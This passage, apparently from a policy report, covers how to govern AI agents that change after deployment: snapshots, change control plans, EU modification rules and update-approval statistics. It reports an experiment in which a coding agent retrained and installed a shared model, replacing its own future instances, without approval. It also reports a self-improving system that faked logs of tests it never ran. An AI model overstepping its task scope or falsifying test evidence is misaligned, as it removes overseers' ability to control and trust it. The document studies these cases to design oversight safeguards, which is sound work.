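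Each quantity ranges from 0 to 1. For memory, Tallam's values give 0.70 × 0.80 × (1 − 0.35) / (0.55 + 0.05), or 0.61.

| Layer | What it contains | What reviewers can inspect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The model's original weights | Behaviour only | 0.07 |
| Alignment training | Trained habits, such as when to refuse | Behaviour only | 0.08 |
| Self-description | Text telling the agent what it is like | All of it, word for word | 0.02 |
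| Memory | Stored notes and past events | The contents, but not their influence | 0.61 |
| Weight changes after release | Further training on the agent's own experience | Very little beyond behaviour | 0.90 |

Tallam chose the values to illustrate the idea and didn't measure them, and the score depends heavily on them. If a company saves dated copies of an agent's memory, it might reasonably raise memory's reversibility from 0.35 to 0.95, which lowers the score from 0.61 to 0.05. Good records can therefore make a layer much easier to govern. Any record should also include tools, which are missing from the five layers, because a new tool changes what the agent can do even if nothing else changes.

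### Restoring the self-description

Tallam tested what happens when someone restores only the most visible layer of an agent. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and started with instructions in its self-description to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced these with instructions to favour quick, decisive answers, then sent the agent repeated messages from users who wanted speed and few caveats, which it could store in its memory. Finally, Tallam restored the original self-description but left the memory in place.

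A second model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers to five tasks, such as what to do about a suspicious payment. The scale ran from 1 to 7, with higher scores for a more decisive style. Answers averaged 2.0 with the careful description and no memory, 7.0 with the decisive description and the memory, and 5.4 after the restoration. About two-thirds of the shift remained ((5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68), but an inspector who read only the self-description would have thought the agent was careful again.

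The experiment used only five tasks and one family of models, which also did the scoring. The users' messages openly asked for fast answers, so the agent may simply have been doing what they wanted. Tallam didn't test an agent that received the same messages under the careful description throughout, and such an agent might have scored just as high.

Tallam then ran a larger pilot, with 240 responses from two small models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. This time the memory held 50 unrelated technical questions and answers, and Tallam compared the meaning of responses numerically instead of using a scoring model. After Tallam restored the description, the average distance from the original responses was still 78% of its earlier value for one model and 80% for the other. But changing the description without adding any memory had moved the responses about as far, and Tallam never restored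 the description and cleared the memory together. Tallam accepts that the pilot can't show that memory was the cause.

The pilot also doesn't measure how much two runs of an unchanged agent would differ, because it compared each original response with itself, which gives a distance of zero. The experiments are weak evidence for any particular number, but they show why recording the self-description alone isn't enough, since anything an agent reads before it acts can affect what it does.

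### Versioned snapshots

Nannini and colleagues recommend saving an agent's tool catalogue, memory and policy bindings at set intervals. Policy bindings are the rules attached to the agent, such as a spending limit or a list of actions that need approval. Tallam's layers are a reason to also save the model version and the agent's self-description.

A snapshot of a purchasing agent taken on a Tuesday might contain the model's dated version, the full text of its instructions, the version and permissions of each tool, and a copy of its memory. It would also record the agent's daily spending limit of $200, the machine it runs on, the company running it and the employee responsible for it.

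Suppose the agent starts ordering from an unknown supplier on Wednesday. An investigator compares Tuesday's snapshot with Monday's and finds one difference, a new note praising that supplier. The investigator loads each snapshot into a test copy and gives each copy the same order 50 times, because agents vary from run to run. If the agent picks the unknown supplier 45 times with Tuesday's memory and twice with Monday's, the note is probably responsible.

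Nannini and colleagues point out that without replayable snapshots, nobody can distinguish this ordinary variation from drift, in which behaviour gradually moves away from what assessors examined. An EU provider then can't tell whether a change is large enough to need a new assessment.

A snapshot taken at midnight won't include a note that the agent wrote at nine and deleted at five, so the log should also record every change to memory. When a model or tool runs on someone else's server, the company can't copy it and can only save the responses it received and replay the task with those.

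### How much developers disclose

The AI Agent Index is the best available survey of what outsiders can learn about AI agents. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information on each of 30 agents and found nothing public for 227 of the 1,350 fields. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* gave an earlier count of 198. Both counts describe information available at the end of 2025, so the increase probably comes from rechecking the entries.

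The gaps are much larger for safety, where 135 of 240 fields are empty. Anthropic's Claude Code has information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus have it in only one. Only four products have a system card (a published safety report) that covers the agent as well as the model inside it.

The Index measures what companies publish, and some may keep good records privately. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents, and only four developers sent substantive comments. But a deployer has to choose a product before it can see private records, and a business customer may never see them. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, combine HubSpot's platform with the customer's instructions. Neither party can fully inspect the other's contribution, so a complete snapshot would need both to cooperate.

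### Update opacity

Even a complete record may not help the people who use the system. Suppose a hospital's program marks a scan as urgent on Monday and, after an update, as routine on Tuesday. A radiologist who can't explain the difference faces what Ferrario and Hatherley (*Update Opacity*, 2026) call update opacity. Some of what the radiologist learned about when to trust the old version may no longer apply.

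They describe three ways this happens. The developer may have kept no usable record of the change, the radiologist may be unable to get the record in time, or the record may be too technical to help. For example, an accurate note that overnight retraining shifted the model's weights is almost useless to a doctor.

Telling users about every update would make the important ones easy to miss, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds. The provider measures qualities such as accuracy, groups the results into levels and treats a move between levels as a reason to escalate. It also tells users about smaller changes that matter for their work. In their simplified example, the top level begins at 90% accuracy. An update that lowers accuracy from 97% to 91% stays within that level but triples the errors from three in 100 to nine, so the provider should still tell the radiologists who use the software.

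Somebody still has to choose the thresholds, and Ferrario and Hatherley accept that no single method can set them. An average can also hide a change, since a program may make 80 errors in 1,000 scans both before and after an update, but on different patients. Showing users the old and new results for a few familiar cases would often tell them more than an accuracy figure.

Copies of distributed software at two hospitals may behave differently on the same day if they have different local data or update schedules. A doctor who works at both needs to know which version each hospital runs.

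### Privacy and the burden on open-source developers

Detailed records can expose the people whose information an agent handles. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent that reads someone's inbox to draft replies processes communications that EU law keeps confidential. A snapshot of its memory could archive those emails, including messages from people who never agreed to use the agent.

A company can reduce the danger by deleting full snapshots after a short time and keeping only their hashes and the version numbers. Investigators could then see that the memory had changed but couldn't replay the agent's behaviour. A few days of full snapshots may be enough for an agent that sorts holiday photographs. Snapshots of an agent that makes payments or advises doctors need to be kept longer, with strict limits on who can open the archive.

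Open-source developers, often unpaid, publish code that anyone may use and change. Listing a library's components usually takes little work, because software can generate much of a bill of materials automatically. But the volunteers behind a project like scikit-learn could not track every copy of it, and Scherer could not even locate all of its contributors. According to FOSSA, a company that sells tools for managing open-source code, the Cyber Resilience Act has a lighter regime for foundations and similar bodies that support open-source projects without commercialising them.

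The duty to record which version is running on which machine fits better with the businesses that build the code into products or run it. They choose when to install an update and can find out which machines have it. This gives small firms extra work, but a firm running one low-risk program shouldn't have to keep the same records as a bank running thousands of agents.

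## Approving changes before they happen

Suppose the supplier of the 1,000 purchasing agents corrects the double-payment fault and offers version 4.3. With good records, the company knows which instances need the correction, but somebody still has to decide whether version 4.3 is safe to install.

Regulators can handle software changes in three ways. They can freeze the software in its assessed state, require a new approval for every change, or approve a class of changes in advance, along with the tests each change must pass.

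Freezing the software keeps the test results valid, because the version in use is the version that passed. It also preserves every fault and security hole, while the world around the software keeps changing. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) points out that shifts in patients, clinical practice and measuring conditions gradually make a static medical model less accurate. Freezing an agent's weights isn't enough to keep its behaviour fixed, since its notes can also change what it does.

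Approving every change works when there are few of them. If each of the 1,000 agents writes ten notes a day and a reviewer spends two minutes on each note, the company needs 333 hours of reviewing a day, or about 42 full-time reviewers. Official approvals take far longer. According to Freyer and colleagues, makers of medical AI in Europe often sell a static model because of the cost and paperwork of reassessment, so a rule meant to control changes also prevents useful ones.

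If regulators approve changes in advance, they assess a procedure once, and the maker then uses it to make many changes. The maker has to be able to describe those changes beforehand, which is difficult when the software behaves in ways its makers don't expect.

### The American change control plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed system of this kind. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. If the agency authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without applying again. The agency proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. The current guidance for AI is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August. The plan has three parts:

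1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make and how the device should perform after each one.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, including the results it must achieve.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

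Suppose a program finds fractures in X-ray images from one brand of machine, and its maker wants to add a second brand. In the description, the maker names the second brand and the accuracy it expects on that brand's images. In the impact assessment, the maker might note the risk that retraining on the new images will make the program worse on images from the first brand.

The protocol must address that danger. The FDA's December 2024 edition of the guidance divides the protocol into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The maker might promise to collect 2,000 images from five hospitals, retrain only the last stage of the model, and release the retrained model only if it misses no more fractures than before on either brand. The maker would also explain how hospitals will receive the update and learn what has changed. The images used for the final test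 must not be used in training, and should generally come from different hospitals than the training images.

According to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*, a manufacturer stays within its plan if it makes only the listed changes, in the way the plan describes. A change therefore falls outside the plan if it is unlisted, even if it would pass every test, or if the manufacturer skips a test. For example, a plan for intensive-care software might allow retraining to reduce false alarms. If the retrained program could also predict an emergency 15 minutes ahead, the manufacturer would need a new application before advertising that ability.

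The plan is for changes that would otherwise require a new submission, usually because they could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Small changes that don't need the agency's approval are left out of the plan, and the manufacturer just records them.

The guidance covers updates made by people and those the software makes automatically, which the FDA calls "continuous learning". In principle, a device could therefore retrain itself every night under an authorised plan. Nobody would be there to notice an odd result, so the automatic tests would have to catch every problem that a careful engineer might have caught.

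US law also limits how far changes made under a plan can spread to other products. Many manufacturers get permission to sell a device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If that older device has changed under a plan, the new one must be compared with the version from before those changes. Otherwise, each product in a series could be judged against a version that the agency had never examined.

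### Fibresolve's planned update

Fibresolve, a program made by the American company IMVARIA, illustrates how software can change under such a plan. It analyses three-dimensional computed tomography (CT) scans of the chest to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Even experts often disagree about whether a patient has this disease or one of more than 200 related ones, and the surgical biopsy that can settle the question is sometimes fatal. The FDA authorised version 1 and a plan for changing it in 2024.

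Version 1 used only the scan. The planned change added a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath). Version 2 combines the two models' results, or uses the original model alone when the extra information is missing.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on scans of the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity is the share of those 83 patients that the program flagged, and specificity is the share of the other 217 that it did not flag.

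| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) | +3.6 points | −1.2 to +9.1 |
| Specificity | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) | +1.4 points | −0.5 to +3.7 |

The plan required only that version 2 be "non-inferior" to version 1, meaning that the data had to rule out a loss of 10 percentage points or more. The lower ends of the intervals are −1.2 and −0.5, so version 2 passed easily on both measures. It also had to meet the targets set for the original device, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%.

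Both intervals include zero, so the study doesn't show that version 2 is an improvement. Each version flagged 63 patients. Version 2 was right about 37 and version 1 about 34, a difference too small to rule out chance.

A margin of 10 points is generous. The developers based it on the uncertainty about version 1, which had a sensitivity of 41.0% and an interval with a lower end of 31.0%. If version 2 had found four fewer of the 83 patients than version 1, a loss of 4.8 points, and the data had a similar spread, the interval for the difference would have reached down to about −9.6 points and the update would still have passed. Several updates in a row could each lose a little sensitivity this way and still be approved.

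Testing both versions on the same patients is a good design, because differences in results can't come from differences in patients. But the study behind version 1's authorisation had already used the same 300 patients. If IMVARIA tests versions 3, 4 and 5 on them too, its developers will gradually learn which designs do well on these particular people, even if no model ever trains on their scans. The company's own researchers also took part in the study.

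Of the 300 patients, 29 had no breathing measurement, so version 2 used the original model for them and its results for them could not be worse. Including these patients reflects how hospitals will use the program, but makes worse performance in the new part slightly harder to detect.

The update added three inputs and a different type of model, which is a large change to make without a new application. It was also a single planned change. The developers trained the new version, froze it and tested it before release, and it doesn't learn from patient data afterwards. Fibresolve is good evidence that advance approval can work for occasional updates by a company that knows what it wants to change, but we can't infer much from it about software that changes every day.

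### When changed software counts as new in the EU

EU law requires a new assessment when a change to a system is substantial. Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change, made after a system is on the market or in use, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk AI or alter its intended purpose.

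Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if only its current deployer will keep using it. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This exception works much like an American change control plan, although the Act specifies far less about what the description must contain.

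For products in general, the European Commission's *Blue Guide* (2022), a handbook on EU product rules, has a three-part test for software changes. An update makes a product substantially modified if:

1. it changes the product's original functions, type or performance in a way that the first risk assessment didn't foresee;
2. it creates a different kind of hazard or raises the level of risk; and
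3. somebody then supplies the modified product or, where the relevant law covers this, puts it into service.

An update that corrects the clock on an internet-connected oven is ordinary maintenance. But if an update lets the owner switch the oven on from the office, it adds a function that nobody assessed and that could start a fire in an empty house, so the manufacturer would have to treat the updated oven as a new product.

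The *Blue Guide* requires all three conditions, so an unforeseen change that adds no danger doesn't count. The AI Act doesn't require added danger, so an unplanned change of purpose counts even if the new purpose is safer than the old one.

### Adaptation, learning and drift

Neither test was written with an agent's daily changes in mind. Nannini and colleagues treat the boundary between expected adaptation and substantial modification as one of the main difficulties for providers of agents. Recruitment is a useful example because the AI Act classes systems that screen job applicants as high-risk. An agent that ranks CVs might change in three ways:

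- It remembers that a certain manager interviews only on Tuesdays. The provider built the memory for this purpose and assessed it, so this is anticipated adaptation.
- Its provider retrains it every month on recruiters' decisions, within limits described in the technical documentation. This is continued learning, and Article 43(4) exempts it as long as the results stay within those limits.
- Its notes accumulate until it starts ranking people with career breaks lower. Nobody planned this or released an update, and there may be no single moment at which the system changed. This is emergent drift.

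Drift is the most worrying of these changes and, without good snapshots, the least likely to trigger a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements if nobody can trace its drift. Their reading is strict but sensible, because a provider who can't tell what has changed has no basis for claiming that the original assessment still applies. When they wrote in April 2026, the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance on behaviour that changes while a system runs.

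The exception's usefulness depends on how precisely a provider has to describe the changes it expects. A description such as "the agent may adapt to users' needs" would cover almost anything and make the exception meaningless. A better description would set a limit that somebody can check. For example, the agent might have to rank the same 200 invented CVs every week, and the provider would suspend it for review if more than three CVs moved into or out of the top 20. The provider wouldn't have to predict why the ranking might change.

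### Later deadlines and a reform of device law

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, became law in July 2026 and gave providers more time to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. The requirements for AI in medical devices and other regulated products now apply from August 2028, a year later than planned. For uses listed in the AI Act itself, such as recruitment, the date moved from August 2026 to December 2027.

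A high-risk system already on the market before its deadline is generally exempt from these requirements until its design changes significantly. This spares providers from reassessing all their old products at once, but gives them a reason to avoid updating an old system even when the update would make it safer.

The Digital Omnibus also lets the Commission limit the AI Act's requirements for products where another law already protects people equally well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the detailed rules. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, expect this to help, but makers of medical AI will still have to coordinate the Act with device, privacy and health-data law. They argue for checking compliance throughout a system's life, with change control as a regular step.

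In December 2025, the Commission separately proposed reforming medical device law to include predetermined change control plans as well. At present, an update may count as both a significant change under device law and a substantial modification under the AI Act. Parliament and the member states are still negotiating the reform.

Freyer and colleagues welcome the plans but object that they cover only changes a manufacturer can foresee when it applies, and that makers of innovative AI often can't foresee how their products will change. Their examples are diagnostic models that learn continuously from new data, and agents that consult databases such as PubMed, a constantly updated index of medical research. A newly published study might change such an agent's advice within days. They add that in the United States, a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept.

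One of these critics works for Philips, which makes medical devices and would benefit from looser rules. Their point is correct, though it partly describes what the plans are for. When a manufacturer wants to make a change it didn't foresee, it is reasonable for somebody outside the company to review it afresh. The objection is more serious for an agent that consults PubMed, because its maker hasn't decided to change anything and would have nothing to submit. Freyer and colleagues want the authorities to define what evidence and monitoring such changes need, and which should lead to a reassessment.

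### Frozen models in aviation

Aviation regulators have so far chosen to freeze machine learning models before approving them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limited its 2024 guidance on machine learning to models that finish learning before approval and then stay fixed. A manufacturer can collect data in service and use it to train a better model, but that model is a new version and needs its own assessment.

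This suits the aircraft industry well. Testing can't show that even unchanging software meets Butler and Finelli's one-in-a-billion target, and a model that learned in flight would soon differ from the one engineers had examined. Aircraft makers also rarely release new versions, so assessing each one is practical. But a model trained on images of today's runways won't adjust by itself when an airport changes its lighting, and a pilot can make up for that only if the software assists rather than acts alone.

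### An agent that retrained its own model

In all of these schemes, a company decides to make a change and then checks whether it needs permission. The AI security company Irregular tested whether an agent might itself decide to make a change, and published the results in September 2026 as *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*.

The researchers used one open-weight model for two jobs. One instance worked as a coding agent, and another powered an application that translated plain English into kelp, a query language the researchers had invented. For example, if a user asked to add a column to a table, the application was supposed to produce the matching kelp command. At first, it got none of the test queries right.

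The researchers told the coding agent that the system was giving users wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle users' queries correctly. They didn't mention training, weights or replacing the model. The agent could read and edit the application's code, and it had the model's weights, tools for training, and the means to deploy a new model.

The agent worked out that the shared model was causing the errors. It retrained the model on data it chose and installed the result. Because both jobs used the same model, the agent had also replaced the model that would power its own future instances.

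The environment strongly affected how often agents proposed retraining. They did so more often when they had the weights and training tools, and less often when there was a clear way to fix the problem in the application's code. More capable models proposed retraining even when nothing in the task or the files suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update than at proposing it.

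Irregular also showed that such an update can cause a model to absorb sensitive information and later repeat it without access to the original source. In a separate demonstration, retraining removed a refusal, a trained habit of declining a certain kind of request. Either change would reach every service that used the model, including those unrelated to kelp.

The experiment shows that this can happen, but is weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary companies. The researchers gave the agent everything it needed, and a company whose agents can't write to its model weights would not have the problem. The invented language also made retraining unusually attractive, because the model couldn't have learned it before. Nothing suggests that the agent was trying to preserve or empower itself. A human engineer with the same instructions might also have retrained the model, but would probably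 have asked before replacing it for everyone.

Irregular recommends that companies control whether an agent may modify a model and how somebody evaluates and approves the result. Training and installing models are normal engineering tasks, and a company may have good reasons to let an agent do either. The danger comes from letting it do both without someone deciding in between whether the new model should be installed. The experiment also shows a weakness in permissions that specify only a goal, since "fix the application" set no limits on which parts of the system the agent could change.

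Agents may soon not need training tools to modify themselves. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) studies models that edit their weights directly, and tests them on repairing a damaged copy of themselves. A company that removed its training tools but left the weights editable would not be protected against such edits.

### Who may change the tests

A company can let an agent propose improvements and test each one before installing it. Several research systems improve themselves this way. tianpan.co's *The Self-Modifying Agent Horizon* (2026) describes a coding agent that reviewed the mistakes of its earlier versions and rewrote its own tools. Early on, it switched from overwriting whole files to editing only the lines that needed changing.

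The arrangement depends on the tests being sound. Suppose the purchasing agent's score is the share of invoices it pays on time. It handles 1,000 invoices, pays all of them by the due date and pays 30 of them twice. Its score is 100%, because double payments don't affect the score. An update that pays more invoices twice but never pays late would also score 100%, and the company would install it.

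*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) analyses this as a loop. An updater, which may be part of the system itself, uses past experience to propose several changes. An evaluator scores them, and the best one becomes part of the next version. A fixed evaluator with a blind spot, like the one for invoices, will keep selecting bad changes. The problem gets worse if the system can also change the evaluator, particularly if the evaluator learns from outputs it previously approved, because its blind spots can then reinforce themselves.

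A system may also interfere with the evidence. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a research program that rewrites its own code and keeps the versions that do well on benchmarks. According to tianpan.co, it faked logs of tests it had not run.

Gong and colleagues therefore want somebody independent to verify and authorise updates. The strictest version of this idea is a rule that the system can never change its own evaluator or update procedure without permission from an authority it can't alter. With ordinary security tools, a company could do this in five steps:

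1. The agent trains a new model in a separate area and submits the file.
2. A different machine, which the agent can't write to, runs the tests. The agent never sees the test questions.
3. The testing program computes the file's hash and sends it with the results to the person responsible.
4. If that person approves, they sign the hash with a secret key that the agent has no means of using.
5. The machines that run the model load only files with a valid signature.

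Under these rules, the agent in Irregular's experiment could still have trained its new model, but the application and future coding agents would have kept using the old one until somebody signed. A predetermined change control plan could fit into the same process. The testing program could automatically sign a change listed in the plan after it passed, and only unlisted changes would have to wait for a person.

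Changes to the tests, the pass marks or the signing rules should need a separate, higher approval than ordinary updates. A bad change to the tests can keep letting bad updates through even after somebody reverses the first one. The person who wants an update released shouldn't be able to lower the pass mark for it. Companies already apply this principle to payments by requiring one employee to request them and another to approve them.

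The separation has drawbacks. Tests go out of date, so the authority has to be willing to change them. If a company makes this too difficult, its tests will no longer resemble real use. A firm with one developer can't divide the roles among its staff and would have to pay an outsider or rely on its supplier. Khan and Saeed point out that a supplier can retrain a model that a hospital's program depends on, which changes the program without any action by the hospital. The hospital's signing key doesn't help if the model runs on the supplier's servers, so the hospital would need a contract that requires advance notice of changes.

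Approval can also become a formality. A reviewer can't read a changed weights file, so they will rely on test results and a summary, which the agent may have written. If 200 updates in a row have been fine, the reviewer probably won't look closely at the next one. Companies can reduce this problem by sending fewer changes for human review and by occasionally submitting a faulty update to see whether anyone rejects it.

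An approval step can't protect against changes that bypass it. An agent's notes take effect as soon as it writes them, and asking a person to approve each one would require the 42 reviewers again. A company therefore has to rely mostly on limiting what the agent can do, whatever its notes contain. For example, a note praising an unknown supplier does much less harm if the agent can only buy from suppliers on a list that it can't edit.

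## Keeping safety evidence valid as the software changes

Suppose the company's testers run 30,000 orders through version 4.3 of the purchasing agent without a failure, enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. A month later the supplier offers version 4.4. The testers can either assume that the update changed nothing important and keep the old results, or run another 30,000 tests for each new version. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in a million takes five weeks at one test a second, so with monthly releases each new version would arrive before they had finished testing the last.

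Test results from one version of a system can be badly wrong for the next. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) cites an AI agent that tests scientific hypotheses and was meant to report a nonexistent effect at most 10% of the time. On one benchmark, it did so 8.2% of the time with the model Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 78% after a switch to Claude Haiku 3.5.

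*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) takes a sensible middle position in which an update reopens only the parts of an evaluation that depend on what changed. If the supplier replaces the purchasing agent's model, the company can keep its test orders and scoring rules, but it needs new evidence about what the agent buys. If updates come too fast for the company to gather that evidence, using the agent this way may be impractical.

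The company also has to know that an update happened. The checklist in *Silent Updates* (2026) includes whether a provider names the exact model version it evaluated and whether it repeats and republishes the safety evaluation after an update.

Keeping old test results after a fix can be more cautious than discarding them. Suppose a program fails its 100th test and the developer corrects the fault. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) recalls a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright, who found it more conservative to count the failure and assume the correction achieved nothing than to start afresh. In this example, starting afresh requires about 30,000 more tests, while keeping the record requires about 47,300. But if the failure comes after 20,000 successful tests, the simple formula makes starting afresh slightly stricter.

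### Small losses that add up

A regulator can limit how much worse each version may be than the one before, as Fibresolve's plan did with its 10-point margin. If the margin is d and the company makes k updates, the total loss can reach k × d. With a margin of 2 points, ten updates can take a program from 90% accuracy to 70%, even if every test along the way is correct. Statisticians call this decline bio-creep, a term from drug trials in which companies compare each new drug with the latest one instead of the original.

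Harmful updates can also pass a test by chance, and the risk that at least one does grows with the number proposed. If a company proposes ten harmful updates and its test has an independent 5% chance of wrongly passing each one, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 50 harmful updates, it is about 92%.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated both problems in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. In their simulation, a manufacturer updates a diagnostic program, which they score on sensitivity and specificity. An update is acceptable if it improves at least one measure and lowers neither by more than 5 points.

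In one simulation, each proposed version is 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that gets worse alternates each time. Every version is acceptable compared with the last, but two updates leave both measures 1.25 points lower. In a second simulation, the proposals improve for fifteen rounds and then alternate between getting worse and getting better. In a third, every proposal is 4 points better on both measures.

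| Approval policy | Slow decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: final sensitivity | Large improvements: average sensitivity over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Compare with all versions, fixed error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
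| Compare with all versions, error budget that can grow | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

Comparing only with the latest version lowered sensitivity by 7 points when the program declined slowly. Comparing only with the original avoided this loss but did poorly when the program improved at first. The original was weak, so a later version could lose most of the improvement and still beat it.

Feng and colleagues designed the last two policies to control errors. Under the fixed budget, a new version must be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. The tests run from the oldest approved version to the newest and stop at the first failure. This prevents bio-creep, because a correctly approved version can't be more than one margin below the best version approved before it.

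The budget limits how often bad versions pass by chance. In the simulations, the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 rounds could be at most 0.2. Each new version's tests use part of this allowance, which becomes available again once those tests are more than 15 rounds old. If the allowance is divided evenly, each version's chance of wrongly passing is limited to a little over 1%, so the manufacturer needs stronger evidence than at the usual 5%.

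The other policy lets a manufacturer earn more budget by proving that a version is better than the current benchmark, which it then replaces. Feng and colleagues chose not to reward approvals alone, because a manufacturer could collect them by alternating between two acceptable versions.

Both policies delay good updates. In the third simulation, every policy that allowed updates ended at about 80% sensitivity, but average sensitivity over the simulation was 75.3% with the fixed budget and 79.0% with every update approved. In a further simulation, the first version had a sensitivity of only 57.4% and improved as data accumulated. The fixed budget then averaged 82.5%, compared with 92.2% for approving everything, a large loss for patients who needed the better version sooner. A strict policy therefore makes most sense when the program already works well. Feng and colleagues accept that no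 automatic policy can control errors indefinitely without large sacrifices, and suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years.

### When the population changes as well

These guarantees assume that the patient population stays the same. Feng and colleagues also simulated conditions in which the better of two versions kept changing, so that bad updates looked good at times. The fixed-budget policy ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for a program that was never updated.

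Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, proposed a policy for approving updates when the population changes over time. It combines several approval strategies, ranging from rejecting every update to accepting every update, and gives more weight to those with better recent results. The program can also decline to make a prediction, for instance by leaving the case to a doctor, but each time it does so it incurs a fixed penalty. Feng proved that the average risk stays below that penalty plus a chosen margin.

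The proof assumes that changes in the population can raise a model's risk by only a limited, known amount at a time. A new disease could break that assumption within weeks. The guarantee also applies to an average over time, so it can hold even when one month is bad. In the simulations, the margin was 60% of the penalty for declining, which is generous.

Feng tested the new policy on models that predicted which patients would die, using ten years of intensive care records from an American hospital. The error score of a model that was never updated rose from 0.08 to 0.10. The new policy kept the average score at about 0.08, but accepting every quarterly update did slightly better, at 0.075. When the task was to predict star ratings from the text of Yelp reviews, simple repeated tests also did slightly better than the new policy. The policy's advantage is that it protects against worse conditions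 than either dataset contained, but Feng could show this only in simulations.

### Tests that developers use again and again

Developers often try several changes, keep the one with the best test score and report that score as the improvement. But the best score is partly due to luck. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured this on five collections of prediction tasks and found that 12.5% to 25.6% of updates accepted this way were no better on new data. Among updates that seemed to gain half a point or less, the share was 38% to 64%.

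Sunaryono's remedy is to choose an update using two-thirds of the data and judge it on the remaining third, rotating which third is held out. The developer accepts the update only if a cautious estimate of its gain exceeds a minimum. This reduced the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less.

The problem is worse for agents that rewrite their own instructions, because they may test hundreds of changes on the same few questions. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) had a separate model propose edits to the prompts of small language models, and at first kept any edit that raised the score on 40 questions. Even when one real improvement was available, 30% to 42% of the kept edits were not improvements.

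ZayxShawn replaced that rule with a test that works like a series of bets. The old and new versions answer the same questions, and the tester ignores any question that both get right or both get wrong. The stake starts at 1. The tester multiplies it by 1.5 when only the new version is right and by 0.5 when only the old one is. The agent adopts the change if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins (1.5⁸ = 25.6). If the new version is no better, the chance of reaching 20 is at most 5%, however long the tester continues. In the experiments, the agent wrongly adopted almost no changes, but the 5% limit applies to each change separately. Over ten worthless changes, the chance of adopting at least one could approach 40%.

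Sun and colleagues instead set one error budget for the software's whole life. The first update gets 6/π², or about 61%, of the budget available for updates. The second gets a quarter of the first update's share, the third gets a ninth, and so on. Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, the shares never exceed the budget, however many updates there are. Later updates need more tests, but the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of updates.

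They tried this on two AI analysts that another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, kept updating. One decided whether two drug products deliver the same amount of the active substance, and the other decided whether to launch a new feature in a shopping app. Neither was supposed to approve a bad product more than 5% of the time. The checks kept the error rates at or below 4.5%, compared with as much as 9.8% and 18.3% without them. With the checks, the analysts were still 82% and 96% as able to recognise good products as they would have been with the best valid updates.

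The method works because the testers could simulate as many fresh drug studies as they liked and knew the right answer to each. A company can't do that as easily for a task such as negotiating with suppliers.

When checking answers takes a lot of work, the company can check only the cases where the two versions differ. If versions 4.3 and 4.4 make different decisions on 60 of 10,000 invoices, their error rates across the 10,000 can't differ by more than 0.6 percentage points. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) turned this into a test that allows for sampling error. The test cleared 56% of harmless updates without anyone checking an answer. For updates that did need checking, the median number of answers checked was 327, compared with 2,906 when cases were chosen at random. The company could also compare each new version with the first one this way, to stop small tolerated losses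 from adding up.

### Assuming the worst about what nobody knows

Old results may still reduce the number of new tests, if an assessor can justify how far they apply. Conservative Bayesian inference is a method for doing this. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and revises it as test results arrive. Hardly anyone can defend a complete prior for a new program, so the conservative version requires less:

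1. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend. For example, they may be 90% sure that a program fails at most once in 10,000 uses.
2. They consider every prior that fits those beliefs.
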